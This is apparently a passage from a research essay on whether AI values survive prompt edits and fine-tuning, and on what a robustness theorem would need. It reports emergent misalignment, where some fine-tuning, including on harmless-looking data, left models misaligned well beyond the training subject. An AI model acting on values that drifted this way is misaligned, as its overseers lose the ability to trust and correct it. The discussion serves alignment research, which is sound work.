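Values survived best when the change could not reach them, as when a model edited its prompt while its weights stayed frozen. Further training could reach them, and in some models it altered behaviour far beyond the subject of the training. Even then, parts of the old values seem to have remained stored in the model, and a designer could try to reconnect them.

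None of these results proves robustness over a class of changes, and more experiments of the same kind would not prove it either. The statistical limits on transplant tests apply here too, and it is also hard to say what the class should be. "All fine-tuning with these settings" is too wide for the models that became misaligned, because it includes the training that misaligned them. Narrowing the class by the amount of training doesn't help. In the controls that Domingues and colleagues used, good answers produced almost no misalignment, while some of the bad answers produced a great deal with the same model, prompts and settings. A limit on how far the weights may move does define a class, but it would probably have to be so strict that the model could learn very little.

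Inspecting training examples one by one and allowing only those that look harmless would not be enough to protect a model's values, because studies have produced emergent misalignment from harmless-looking examples, such as aesthetic preferences. Excluding every dataset that would change the model's values would again make the theorem true by definition. The theorem still needs a description of safe training data that someone could check before training starts, and a reason why such data leaves the values alone.
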